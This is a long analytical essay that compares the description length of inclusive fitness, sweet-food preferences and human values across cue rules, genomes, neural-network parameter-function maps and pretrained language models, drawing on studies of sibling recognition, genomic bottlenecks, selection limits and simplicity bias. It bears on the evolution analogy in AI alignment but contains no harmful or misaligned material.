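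They proposed two cues for recognizing siblings. An older child sees its mother caring for a newborn, which is strong evidence that the baby is a brother or sister. A younger child was not alive when its older siblings were born, so it has to rely on how long they live together while it grows up. The proposed system combines these cues into a kinship index, one number for each familiar person. A higher index increases both the willingness to help that person and the aversion to having sex with them.

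More than 600 people, most of them around 20, answered questions about their siblings. To measure altruism, Lieberman and colleagues asked 154 of them how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. Their answers covered 287 sibling pairs. Other participants ranked 19 wrongs, including sex between a brother and sister, or rated how disgusting they would find sexual contact with their own sibling.

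In the 185 pairs without the newborn cue, altruism rose with the years the siblings had lived together (correlation 0.41). In the 102 pairs with the cue, altruism was high and the years together made almost no difference. The three measures of attitudes to incest showed the same pattern. A person who had not seen the mother with the newborn needed about 14 to 18 years of living with the sibling to reach the level of those who had.

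People also responded to these cues when they knew that the sibling was not a blood relative. In 22 pairs with an older step-sibling or adoptive sibling, altruism rose with years together (0.38). Disgust also rose with years together in 16 such pairs of men and their sisters (0.47). These groups are small. But younger siblings who believed that the other was a closer relative also tended to be more altruistic, even after allowing for years together.

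The study is correlational, and nobody asked the participants what they had seen as children. Lieberman and colleagues counted the newborn cue as present if a participant had lived with the sibling since its birth and was certain that they had the same mother. Later evidence on years together is mixed. Lieberman and colleagues found that moral opposition to incest rose with years spent with a sibling of the opposite sex but not of the same sex. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* reports an effect for same-sex siblings but not for opposite-sex ones, though it has little data.

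A simple version of the proposed system is

`if M j 1 ÷ Y j T`

where `M j` is true if the child saw its mother caring for j as a newborn, `Y j` is the number of years they have lived together, and `T` is 16 years. The program has eight symbols and costs 40 bits. The count is exact, but the program is only a guess at what the brain computes.

The program does not compute relatedness. For an adopted older brother who has lived in the house for 16 years, it returns 1 although relatedness is 0. For a full sister who grew up in another family, it returns 0 although relatedness is 1/2. It also leaves out b and c, the other two terms in Hamilton's rule. The 40 bits therefore describe a rule that usually agreed with relatedness in ancestral families, and inclusive fitness has no 40-bit description in this language.

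The two functions can agree well in ordinary cases without being the same. In *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs*, a large sample of people chose which of two inbreeding scenarios to avoid, and their decisions closely followed the predictions of inclusive fitness theory. Those decisions depended at least partly on people's own estimates of relatedness, and the study did not examine how people make those estimates.

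Smell tracks genes more closely than shared housing does. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* mentions studies in which related rodents that had grown up apart still adjusted their help and aggression towards each other. Jill Mateo and Robert Johnston reported in 2000 that golden hamsters raised from birth among unrelated animals reacted differently to the smells of unfamiliar relatives and non-relatives. This suggests that a hamster compares other animals' smells with its own. Under the rule `> t D o i o j`, i treats j as kin if the difference `D` between their odours is below a threshold `t`. The rule has seven symbols and takes 35 bits.

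Like the simulator's program, the hamster's rule compares the animal with another one, but only on the genes that affect smell. It therefore counts a stranger who smells similar as kin, but not a brother who differs in those few genes. The rule also depends on a nose that can detect these differences and on the animal's ability to recognise its own smell.

### Paying for "mother" and "infant"

The 40-bit count for the sibling rule leaves out the bits needed to define its terms. The symbol `M` assumes that the child can identify its mother, recognise an infant and notice that the mother is caring for the infant. If the description length of inclusive fitness includes the concept of a gene, the description length of the cue rule has to include these concepts too.

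One possible definition of the mother is the individual most often nearby while the child was being fed:

`most x count t & near x t fed t`

This takes ten symbols. An infant might be defined as anything that is small, cries and has large eyes, which takes eight. If "caring for" means that mother and infant are together on more than a certain number of occasions, substituting these definitions for `M j` lengthens the rule from eight symbols (40 bits) to 32 (160 bits). The addition is exact, but the definitions are guesses that would count a wet nurse as the mother and perhaps a puppy as an infant.

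The longer program still contains symbols such as `near`, `cries` and `eyes`, and it relies on recognising the same individual over many years. Some of these need circuits of their own, so the full description is probably thousands of bits long, though nobody has measured it. Byrnes guessed that all of the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode. At ten symbols a line and five bits a symbol, a thousand lines would be 50,000 bits, and detecting siblings would be a small part of that.

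### Where the ranking reverses

The table compares inclusive fitness with a much more modest target, "sweet food is good". If an animal has a signal for sweet taste, that target takes two symbols, `reward sweet`.

| Language | Takes for granted | Inclusive fitness, or the nearest thing to it | "Sweet food is good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | r, b and c | 25 bits (exact) | No word for it |
| Simulated world | Agents, genotypes, payoffs | 70 bits for the reward of Rosseau and colleagues, 145 after corrections (exact) | No word for it |
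| Records | Genotypes, partners, numbers of offspring | 195 bits with r, b and c, 25 without them (exact) | No word for it |
| Cues | Tastes, smells, sights, familiar individuals | No known program; probably tens of thousands of bits (guess) | 10 bits (exact) |

Sweetness is a simpler target than inclusive fitness only in the language of cues. An animal can represent sweetness in ten bits, but to represent inclusive fitness it would have to build the concepts of genes, copies and descent out of sights and smells. The other three languages, including the records, can express inclusive fitness but not sweetness.

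However, this depends less on the languages as a whole than on single symbols in them. The richer world that Rosseau and colleagues plan to use contains food. If its simulator has a symbol for the food an agent has just eaten, the reward "food is good" is `F i` and takes ten bits, while their three versions of genetic success take 50, 55 and 115. Adding that one symbol is enough to reverse the ranking. Similarly, an animal with an organ that sensed how many copies of its genes were in the population could represent its genetic success in ten bits. The ranking result from the invariance theorem doesn't rule out such reversals, because none of the four languages is universal.

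A fairer comparison also counts the bits needed to define the terms each target is written in. Sweetness is a single signal for the brain, but the genome has to build the receptor. A receptor protein of 800 amino acids takes 2,400 letters of DNA, or 4,800 bits at two bits a letter, not counting any wiring. If inclusive fitness takes 50,000 bits in terms of cues, sweetness is still about ten times shorter, though this is much less than the 5,000 to 1 ratio the table suggests. The 50,000 figure is a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

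It is unclear which target is shorter on a bare machine, where the words themselves must be defined, since a full description of sweetness might need some chemistry and a full description of inclusive fitness needs heredity. In a language that already has words for both, such as English or the language a trained neural network acquires from text, the difference in length is tiny. If a letter for sweetness is added to the algebra, "sweet food is good" becomes `> s 0`, which takes 15 bits, against 25 for Hamilton's rule. This ten-bit difference is too small to explain why people like sugar but do not pursue inclusive fitness.

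## Which descriptions are short for natural selection

Unlike those four languages, the genotype-phenotype map has a vocabulary that nobody chose. The map is the process that turns a genome into a body and its behaviour, and in its language a description of a trait is a genome that builds it.

A natural measure of such a description's length is the number of bits needed to pick out the genomes that build the trait. If a share P of all random genomes build it, that takes log₂(1/P) bits. A trait that one genome in 1,024 builds has a ten-bit description. A trait that needs a particular nucleotide (one of the four letters of DNA) at each of n places has a description of 2n bits, because a random genome has all of them with probability 1/4ⁿ. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) uses a more general version, which compares how probable each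 genome or trait is with and without selection and expresses the difference in bits.

P depends on chemistry and development, not on what selection later kept, so researchers can estimate it by sampling genomes at random. This avoids the circularity of choosing a language after seeing the results. But the estimates so far cover only molecules and simple models. For a whole animal, researchers know only roughly how much information the genome can hold and how fast selection could add it.

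### The capacity of the genome

The human genome has about three billion nucleotides at two bits each, so it can hold at most six billion bits. *Lost in translation* compares this to the content of an old compact disc. But much of the sequence is partly random. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) naively estimates that at least 7 per cent of the genome carries information relevant to reproduction, which comes to 49 megabytes, or about 390 million bits.

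The true figure could be lower or higher. Hledík and colleagues estimate that less than 15 per cent of the genome is under detectable selection, and they think these regions hold less than two bits per nucleotide pair because other sequences would often do the same job. But the rest of the genome could hold a lot of information in slight biases toward particular nucleotides at very many sites.

The earlier guess for inclusive fitness, written in terms of an animal's cues, was 50,000 bits, or about one part in 8,000 of the 390 million bits. Even if that guess is ten times too low, a shortage of room in the genome does not explain why humans lack a concept of inclusive fitness.

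The genome's capacity is small only in comparison with the brain. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, counts 10¹¹ neurons with about a thousand connections each. Naming the neuron at the other end of a connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a full list takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even at the much more cautious one bit per connection used in *Lost in translation*, the list is about 17,000 times too long.

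A small animal's genome can have room to specify every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection takes about 91,000 bits, and its genome can hold 200 million bits (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*).

Zador calls the mismatch in larger animals the genomic bottleneck. It quantifies the DNA funnel that Hubinger and his co-authors describe. Since the genome can't list the connections, it has to contain rules for making them. A trait has a short description in this language if a few rules produce it. For example, a brain wired as a grid needs only the rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours.

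Rules can produce surprisingly specific behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and Zador reports that mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. The genome evidently encodes this behaviour, though nobody knows how many bits that takes.

### Networks grown from a small genome

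Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested how much of a trained neural network can pass through such a bottleneck. They used a small network as the genome of a large one. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces the whole large network.

The large network trains briefly on its task, the small network learns to reproduce the resulting weights, and the large network starts again from this imperfect copy. Shuvaev and colleagues repeated this cycle 500 times for handwritten digit recognition, then measured how well a large network performed with the weights from its genome, before any training.

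| Task | Weights in the large network per weight in the genome | Result without practice | Result of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 | 79% correct | 98% correct |
| Colour photographs, ten categories | 92 | 76% correct | 89% correct |
| BeamRider, a video game | up to about 3,500 | nearly as good as after training | |
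| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 4.9 | close to the final level | |

Guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy on the first three rows. The genome in the first row has 1,973 weights, or about 63,000 bits at 32 bits per weight. That is an upper bound, since less precise weights might work as well. An innate ability to tell ten digits apart could therefore take about as many bits as the guess for inclusive fitness.

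The genome also influenced which solution the networks found. The HalfCheetah task rewards moving forward, and networks that started from random weights often learned to tumble on their heads or glide on their backs. Those that started from a compressed genome ran normally. When Shuvaev and colleagues made gravity 50 per cent stronger, the compressed networks adapted faster, because the others first had to unlearn tumbling and gliding. In this task, the shorter description was closer to what the designers intended.

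A genome trained on one task did not always help a network learn another. A network whose genome was trained on handwritten digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a network with random weights. When a genome trained on colour photographs was used for reading house numbers, the first layers it specified sped up learning, but the last two slowed it down. Early layers respond to simple features of an image, and late layers respond to the categories of a particular task. This fits the view that a genome needs little information to use sensory signals and much more to use learned concepts.

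Later work has varied the method. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the genome stores a probability distribution for each connection instead of a fixed strength. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), a small network generated the weights of a recurrent network, whose activity feeds back into itself. The recurrent network did as well as one trained directly on a parity task and one other, and its weights were far more compressible. The difficulty of a task may thus be a poor predictor of how long a genome has to be.

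These experiments show that a short genome for a task can exist, but not that natural selection would find it. Shuvaev and colleagues trained both networks by gradient descent, and they acknowledge that writing what an individual has learned back into its genome resembles Lamarck's theory more than Darwin's. The 2026 study leaves evolutionary algorithms to future work.

### Bits per generation

Selection adds information to a genome only when some organisms have more offspring than others. Hledík and colleagues measure this variation by

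C = Σ x_g w_g log₂ w_g,

where x_g is the share of the population with genotype g and w_g is that genotype's number of offspring divided by the average. If half the population has no offspring and the other half has twice the average, C is ½ × 2 × log₂ 2, which is one bit.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura in 1961 and R. P. Worden in 1995 concluded, according to Hledík and colleagues, that a genome gains at most C bits per generation. Both left chance out of their models. Hledík and colleagues include it and prove a much looser limit:

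ΔD ≤ kNC,

where ΔD is the information gained in one generation and N is the size of the population. The factor k is 1 for asexual organisms and 2 when selection acts on both parents. In a sexual population of 10,000, the selection in the example could add up to 20,000 bits per generation instead of one.

A single new gene variant shows where the factor N comes from. Without selection, a variant that starts in one of N organisms takes over the population with probability 1/N. If selection makes its success certain at once, by letting only that organism reproduce, the gain is log₂ N bits. C is also log₂ N, so the gain is one bit per unit of C. Much weaker selection, which shifts the odds slightly over many generations, can yield up to N bits per unit. Strong selection yields less per unit because most of C goes into making the variant spread quickly, and the speed leaves no trace in the genome.

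For their own estimate, Hledík and colleagues take an effective population of 10,000, k = 2 and C = 0.03. The limit is then

2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation,

or 600 million bits in a million generations, a tenth of what the human genome can hold. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore wasteful, and because changing conditions may have undone earlier gains.

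With the same figures, evolving a 50,000-bit concept of inclusive fitness would take at least 84 generations. Under the older limit of 0.03 bits per generation, it would take about 1.7 million generations, or more than 40 million years at 25 years per generation. Whether evolution had time to produce such a goal therefore depends heavily on which limit applies, and the newer limit is more general.

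Even the newer limit doesn't show that evolution could have done it, because the limit assumes that all of C goes into this one goal. Only differences in offspring count towards C, so if a partial model of genes didn't affect how many children early humans had, it contributed nothing to C and the limit for it was zero, however large the population.

Selection also has to maintain the information it has accumulated, because mutation keeps damaging it. Older calculations put the limit at about 1/μ sites, where μ is the mutation rate per site per generation. At the human rate of roughly one in a hundred million, the limit is about 100 million sites, and 50,000 bits need only 25,000 sites if each holds two bits.

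Hledík and colleagues also simulated a population of 40 organisms with 1,000 genes affecting one trait. Selection was so weak that each gene was only slightly more likely than chance to be in its better form. This amounts to 0.088 bits of information about the trait per gene, or 88 bits in total. A preference could have a definite length in the genome even if no single site showed clear signs of selection for it.

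### Short descriptions in molecules and models

Capacity and rate limit every trait equally. Among traits of equal benefit, only the map from genotype to phenotype can make some easier to reach than others. Dingle, Camargo and Louis published a bound showing that random inputs must rarely produce any given output with a long description. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, looked for this pattern in nature.

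One study first examined 34,287 protein complexes from a public database. A protein complex is a cluster of several protein molecules bound together. The study measured a cluster's complexity by the number of different kinds of binding surface it needs, since a symmetrical cluster can reuse the same surface. Among clusters of six proteins, the most frequent all had low complexity, and symmetrical clusters were far more common than they are among all possible clusters of that size.

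Usefulness could also explain this, if symmetrical clusters work better. Johnston and colleagues therefore simulated square tiles that stick together into shapes, and gave all 13,079,255 shapes made of 16 tiles the same fitness. The 17 most symmetrical shapes are about a millionth of the total, yet they made up about 30 per cent of the shapes that took over a simulated population. Since all the shapes were equally fit, these took over so often because mutation produced them more often, not because selection favoured them.

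RNA provides a test with natural sequences. An RNA strand folds back on itself, and the pattern of its bonds can be written as a row of dots and brackets, which a compression program can shorten. About three million patterns are possible for strands of 30 letters, but a database of 40,554 natural strands contains only 17,603 of these patterns, and the common ones tend to compress well. A pattern's frequency in nature correlates at 0.71 with its frequency when a computer folds random sequences. The correlation is 0.92 for strands of 100 letters, which Johnston and colleagues grouped into broad shapes.

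The last system is closer to behaviour, because its output is a process in time. A standard model of yeast cell division has 60 equations and 156 adjustable parameters. Johnston and colleagues tried five million random settings of the parameters and recorded how the level of one molecular complex rose and fell over a cycle. Simple curves were exponentially more frequent than complicated ones. The curve of real yeast was both the simplest and the most frequent they found.

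In these cases description length predicts something about evolution, in a language that nobody fitted to the outcome. But the language differs between systems. Researchers measure complexity by binding surfaces for proteins and with a compression program for RNA, and neither language can express a preference. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* finds the same bias in biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins's computer program grows from a few numbers. It also warns that clear evidence will be harder to get for real development, where data are scarcer and the systems are harder to study.

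The bias may not exist for behaviour. Johnston and colleagues say it could be weak for complex traits that many genes affect, and that their arguments may then fail. Human values appear to be such traits, if Miller is right that many genes influence each one. Selection also gains information most efficiently for these traits, because each gene is under weak selection. So the language of the molecular experiments may not apply to the part of the genome that would probably encode a goal.

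### Short criteria and short optima

Someone who thinks inclusive fitness is simple might still hope to connect it with what evolves, and Dingle's preprint *Fitness, Optima, and Simplicity* (not peer reviewed) begins such an argument. If f is a function with a short description, then "the shape that maximises f" is a short description of the best shape. Shapes that suit a simple requirement should therefore be simple, and mutation should produce them relatively often. His examples include branching lungs, which fill space efficiently, and plants that have to catch light without falling over.

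This works for requirements that physics sets, which are much the same everywhere. The reproductive success w(t, e) of a trait t also depends on the environment e. If t* is the best trait in e, then

K(t*) ≤ K(w) + K(e) + O(1),

so a short w guarantees a short t* only if the environment is short as well. Dingle himself excludes requirements that are specific to an environment, such as that of an RNA molecule that has to bind to one particular target. Human ancestors lived in a complicated environment, so a short selection criterion tells us very little about how long their best traits had to be.

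*Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* gives an example in which the best string is the one closest to the first n binary digits of pi. These digits have a short description but look random, so the compression programs that biologists use would rate the string as complex. A trait with a short description on a universal machine therefore may not have a short one by the measures that predicted the frequencies of RNA shapes.

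### Models in which complexity costs fitness

A short description could also matter after a trait appears, if organisms with complicated rules or preferences have fewer offspring. Rappeport and Nitzan (2025), in *Fitness and Overfitness*, show how this can happen even when complexity does not directly reduce fitness. In their model, each organism is a function that turns a cue from the environment, such as the temperature, into a response. The organism's complexity is its number of adjustable parameters, and the environment's complexity is the number of parameters in the ideal response. Organisms multiply in proportion to how close their responses are to the ideal.

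In each generation, the organism with the highest fitness usually belongs to the most complex group. But the group that eventually takes over has about as many parameters as the environment requires. In a group with too many parameters, some member always fits the chance conditions of the current generation, but a different member fits those of the next, so none spreads steadily. Rappeport and Nitzan call this overfitness. It is the same effect as overfitting in statistics, because their populations grow according to the same equation that Bayesian learning uses to update the probabilities of hypotheses. Environments that change frequently favour still simpler organisms.

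This suggests that a goal with a longer description is at a disadvantage only if the extra length brings no lasting benefit. The model contains no goals and no mutation, so we can't use it to determine whether a concept of inclusive fitness would have brought lasting benefits.

DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, model preferences directly. Two players each choose an effort, a for the first and b for the second, and the first player's payoff in fitness is

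a(κb + m − a),

where κ measures how much one player's effort helps the other and m is a positive constant. Each player maximises their own payoff plus α times the other's. Previous work had shown that the only stable value is α = κ/(2 − κ). If κ is 1/2 and m is 1, α is 1/3. Two players who care only about their own payoff each choose an effort of 2/3 and get about 0.44. Two who give the other's payoff a weight of one third choose 3/4 and get about 0.47. Caring about the other player pays because the other player knows about it and responds with more effort.

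DiGiovanni and colleagues then let players commit to a fixed effort without calculating anything, and penalized players who did calculate. In a single game, the fixed effort of 2/3 became the only stable strategy. Across many games, however, a player with fixed efforts needs a separate number for each game, while a player with preferences needs only α. In their numerical experiments, preferences that take account of others won again when the penalty for each game-specific number was large enough.

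Complexity costs can therefore favour goals over habits, since one goal can cover many situations. But the goal that evolves need not be fitness, even when fitness has a very short description. In this model, the players' preferences are written in terms of payoffs, so setting α to zero gives a pure concern for one's own fitness. Selection still moves the population away from that preference, for strategic reasons.

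### Measuring the length of a goal

Nobody appears to have measured the length of any goal, including inclusive fitness, in the language of the genotype-phenotype map. Researchers have come close for gene activity. Hledík and colleagues cite experiments that put random DNA sequences in front of a gene in yeast or bacteria and recorded how active the gene became. The share of random sequences that produce the right activity directly gives the number of bits. The same method won't work for preferences, because an animal with a random genome does not develop.

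A computer simulation could do better. It would place agents in a world like the richer one that Rosseau and colleagues plan, and grow each agent's brain from a small genome, as Shuvaev and colleagues do. Selection would act only on how many copies of its genes an agent leaves. Researchers would vary the genome's size and look for the smallest genome whose agents still choose what maximises inclusive fitness when the proxies mislead them. To make the proxies mislead, they could raise some agents with unrelated companions, or add a sweet food that causes infertility. Repeating the procedure for the goal of eating sweet food would give a second description length, in the same language, to compare with the first.

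The three views predict different results. If inclusive fitness is simple in any language, the genome that encodes it as a goal should be only slightly larger than the one for sweet food. If the critics are right about sensory primitives, that genome should be much larger, and the gap should shrink when the agents get a sense organ that detects copies of their genes. If the process matters more than the length, gradient descent should find a working genome at a size where selection keeps failing. The lengths would apply only to the simulated brains and the way they grow, so they could not replace the guess of 50,000 bits for humans, but they would be the first measured lengths for such a goal.

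## Which descriptions are short for neural network training

A description length measured for a genome would apply to neural networks only if training favoured the same short descriptions. Pope thinks it does not. He attributes most of the difference between the results of evolution and deep learning to how genomes and network weights map to behaviour. A genome affects behaviour mostly through learning, while a network's weights produce it directly. One of Pope's critics answered that the warning from evolution doesn't depend on the two maps being alike. The critic argued that most functions that fit a complicated set of training examples go wrong in new situations, and saw no reason to expect neural networks to be biased towards the ones that don't.

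Both positions depend on which functions the parameter-function map favours, and researchers have measured this directly for small networks.

### Functions that random weights produce

The parameter-function map takes a network's weights and returns the function the network computes with them. To measure the map's bias, researchers draw weights at random many times, without training, and count how often each function appears. A function that appears with probability P has a description length of log₂(1/P) bits in the language of the map, by the same measure as for genomes.

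A single artificial neuron is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that it receives two signals, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1, and that it switches on when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0.

Let w₁, w₂ and b each be a random number between −1 and 1. There are 16 possible functions of two signals. The neuron is on for every input with probability 13/48 (27 per cent), and off for every input with the same probability. The probability that it is on only when both signals are on is 1/48 (2 per cent). It never computes parity, which is on if exactly one signal is on, because no choice of weights can produce that function.

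Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, sampled random weights for a larger network with seven on-off input signals, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one output. Seven signals have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The probability of getting a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose, in line with the simplicity-bias bound. Functions that could be written as shorter logical formulas also tended to be more probable.

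If real data are fairly simple too, this bias could explain why networks often work on inputs they were not trained on. But nobody could change the bias much, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to vary the bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Each neuron applies an activation function to its weighted sum. When that function is tanh, an S-shaped curve, the bias weakens as the random weights get larger. They built networks of ten layers with 40 neurons each, again with seven on-off signals, and drew 100 million random settings of the weights. To estimate a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs in a row and compressed them with a standard method.

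They then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the other half. Networks that started with small weights did much better than chance when the target was simple, and they usually learned a function even simpler than the target. Networks that started with large weights usually learned a function more complicated than the target and made more mistakes. Both did badly on very complicated targets.

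The networks with large weights also had a strong simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This was not enough to make simple functions likely overall, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If every function of complexity K has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), each level of complexity gets about the same total probability, because it contains about 2^K functions. The networks with small weights came close to this. If the probability is instead proportional to 2^(−K/2), any one simple function is still more likely than any one complicated function, but the total probability of a level grows as 2^(K/2), a factor of 32 for every ten bits. Almost every function that such a network produces is therefore complicated.

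Mingard and colleagues also predicted what training would find. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity before training by how well the best functions at that level fit the data. The predictions matched the main trends in 1,000 networks trained by a form of gradient descent, which supports Pope's view that the map matters more than the search. However, this result is for functions of seven signals, which random sampling can reach. An earlier version of the study, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), reports a similar pattern for images. Networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 colour photographs made more errors when they started with larger weights or had more layers. The researchers caution that much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases other than simplicity.

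In a commentary for the University of Oxford, Ard Louis writes that this bias has the same mathematical form as the one his group found in evolution, for example in protein complexes. The description languages still differ, and a protein's short description doesn't show which functions a network would be biased towards.

### The architecture and the input encoding

The language of the map also changes when engineers alter the network. The single neuron shows this even when the only change is how the signals are written. Suppose that an "off" signal is −1 instead of 0, and the weights are drawn as before:

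| Function | Signals written as 0 and 1 | Signals written as −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | 27% (1.9 bits) | 8% (3.6 bits) |
| On if the first signal is on | 4% (4.6 bits) | 8% (3.6 bits) |
| On only if both signals are on | 2% (5.6 bits) | 6% (4.0 bits) |
| On if exactly one signal is on | Never | Never |

When signals are coded as 0 and 1, a signal that is off adds nothing to the sum, so b alone often determines the result. When they are coded as −1 and 1, both weights always affect the sum, and "always on" is no more likely than copying the first signal. "Both signals" is 3.7 bits longer than "always on" under the first coding but only 0.4 bits longer under the second, although the neuron and the task are the same.

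Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared whole architectures in *Neural Redshift*. They gave networks random weights, computed their outputs on a grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern by how rapidly it varies, the order of the polynomials needed to reproduce it, and how well it compresses. The three measures agreed closely.

Networks with ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero, almost always produced simple patterns, whatever their depth and weight size. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, the patterns became much more complicated as depth and weight size increased. Two components of most modern networks made patterns simpler. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer, removed the effect of weight size, and residual connections, which let values skip a layer, kept complexity low at any depth. Multiplying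 internal values together, as attention layers do, raised complexity, while adding neurons to a layer had no effect on it. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias towards any frequency. With random weights, its patterns looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was useless in practice.

These differences lasted through training. In one task, the inputs were rows of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the correct answer depended on the remainder when their sum was divided by 10, 7 or 4. With smaller divisors, the answer changes more often as the sum rises. ReLU networks learned only the version with 10. On the other two, they fitted the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with the other activations learned all three versions after Teney and colleagues tuned a multiplier that sets how complicated the networks' functions tend to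 be.

Another of their experiments resembles the problem of proxies more closely. Each input was an image of a handwritten digit next to a band of colour, and in the training data the correct answer increased with both the digit and the strength of the colour. A network could do well by using the digit, as intended, or by using only the colour, which is easier. Networks that favoured simple functions relied on the colour. Those with a somewhat higher multiplier did best on the digit, and those with the highest multipliers did less well than these. All the networks had the same training data, so the architecture determined whether a network learned the target or the proxy.

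This is partly true of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights, started it on a random token (a word or piece of a word) and let it generate 100 more. They repeated this 1,000 times. The sequences were fairly simple and repetitive. Replacing the usual activation function with tanh or sine made them more complicated, while switching to ReLU made them simpler.

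Nobody can sample the functions of a large trained model in this way. *Compressibility Measures Complexity (2025)* tests a different approach on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. It measures how far a model can be compressed by rounding off its weights, and compares this to a quantity from singular learning theory that reflects how freely the weights can vary without making the model worse. The two had a nearly linear relationship over much of training. Both quantities describe a whole network, so they do not give the length of any one concept or goal inside it.

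### The pretrained model as a reference language

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large amount of text, and all later training starts from the resulting weights. The relevant description length of a target is therefore its length given those weights (θ in formulas).

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure such lengths. For a task T and a required score δ, they define

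C(T_δ | θ) = min { |p| : p, given θ, scores at least δ on T },

where |p| is the length of the program p in bits. They had to choose a reference language as well. Their programs are in Python, and code in existing libraries is free. Since nobody can compute the minimum, they looked for short programs in three ways. A program can contain compressed training examples and continue the model's training on them, it can contain a small set of extra weights, or it can contain a compressed prompt. Each program gives an upper bound.

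On a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent without help. A program of 4,358 bits, the length of about 545 characters of plain text, raised the largest model's score to 72.2 per cent. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tested a smaller model, with 7 billion weights, at three stages of development. With random weights, no program they tried scored above 1.1 per cent. After pretraining, the best score was 67.6 per cent, but reaching it took a program of about five million bits. After the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no more improvement. Part of this reduction in length may come from practice, because developers had included training problems for the same test.

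The same approach gives a length for inclusive fitness. The phrase "maximise inclusive genetic fitness" is about five tokens long. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits, so the phrase takes at most about 83 bits. It takes fewer if the code is based on the model's predictions, because a token with predicted probability p then takes only log₂(1/p) bits. For instance, if the model assigns "fitness" a probability of 0.9 after the first four tokens, that word takes 0.15 bits instead of 16.6.

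Even 83 bits is about 600 times shorter than the guess of 50,000 bits for an animal that has only its senses. The difference comes from the vocabulary, which the model has already learned in pretraining. Seven billion weights at 16 bits each come to 112 billion bits, and these encode whatever the model has learned about genes, offspring and relatedness from the text of biologists. A pretrained model thus resembles the machine built for one target, except that it has a very large number of targets built in. "Maximise human flourishing" is about as long as the phrase about fitness. In this language, at the level of names, human values are therefore not noticeably more complicated than inclusive fitness, and the comparison in Soares's essay is unsupported.

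Names also remove part of the difficulty that Turner described for genomes, which cannot specify in advance where in the brain a learned concept will be. A developer can refer to trees in any language model trained on English by writing "trees", wherever the model's weights store the concept.

But the 83 bits specify only a reference to inclusive fitness, and a model can process the phrase without adopting what it refers to as an inner goal. If someone types it into a chat window, the model may write an essay about Hamilton or draw up a plan for having many children, but the next user's conversation will be unaffected. For the phrase to become a goal, something in the model would have to pursue whatever the phrase refers to, in every situation. The length of the goal is at most the 83 bits plus the length of that mechanism, which nobody has measured. The nearest figures come from a test of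 whether models follow simple instructions about their answers. The pretrained model with 7 billion weights needed about 25 million bits to reach its best score, while after assistant training about 10,000 were enough. So a mechanism for acting on instructions may take few bits to specify in an assistant and many in the model it came from. However, following an instruction about the format of an answer is very different from pursuing a goal when nobody has asked for it.

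### Bits absorbed during training

A prompt is only one way to change a model's behaviour. Developers more often train it further on examples, a step known as fine-tuning, and the question then is how much information the examples put into the weights. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose the measure

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − nL.

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer to example i using the model's predictions just before it trains on that example. The number of examples is n, and L is the average number of bits needed to encode the answer to a new example using the finished model's predictions. Suppose four answers take 8, 3, 1 and 1 bits in turn, and each new answer takes one bit with the finished model. The excess description length is then 13 − 4 = 9 bits. If the answers are fair coin tosses,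 100 of them take 100 bits and each new toss still takes one bit with the finished model, so the excess is zero however long training lasts.

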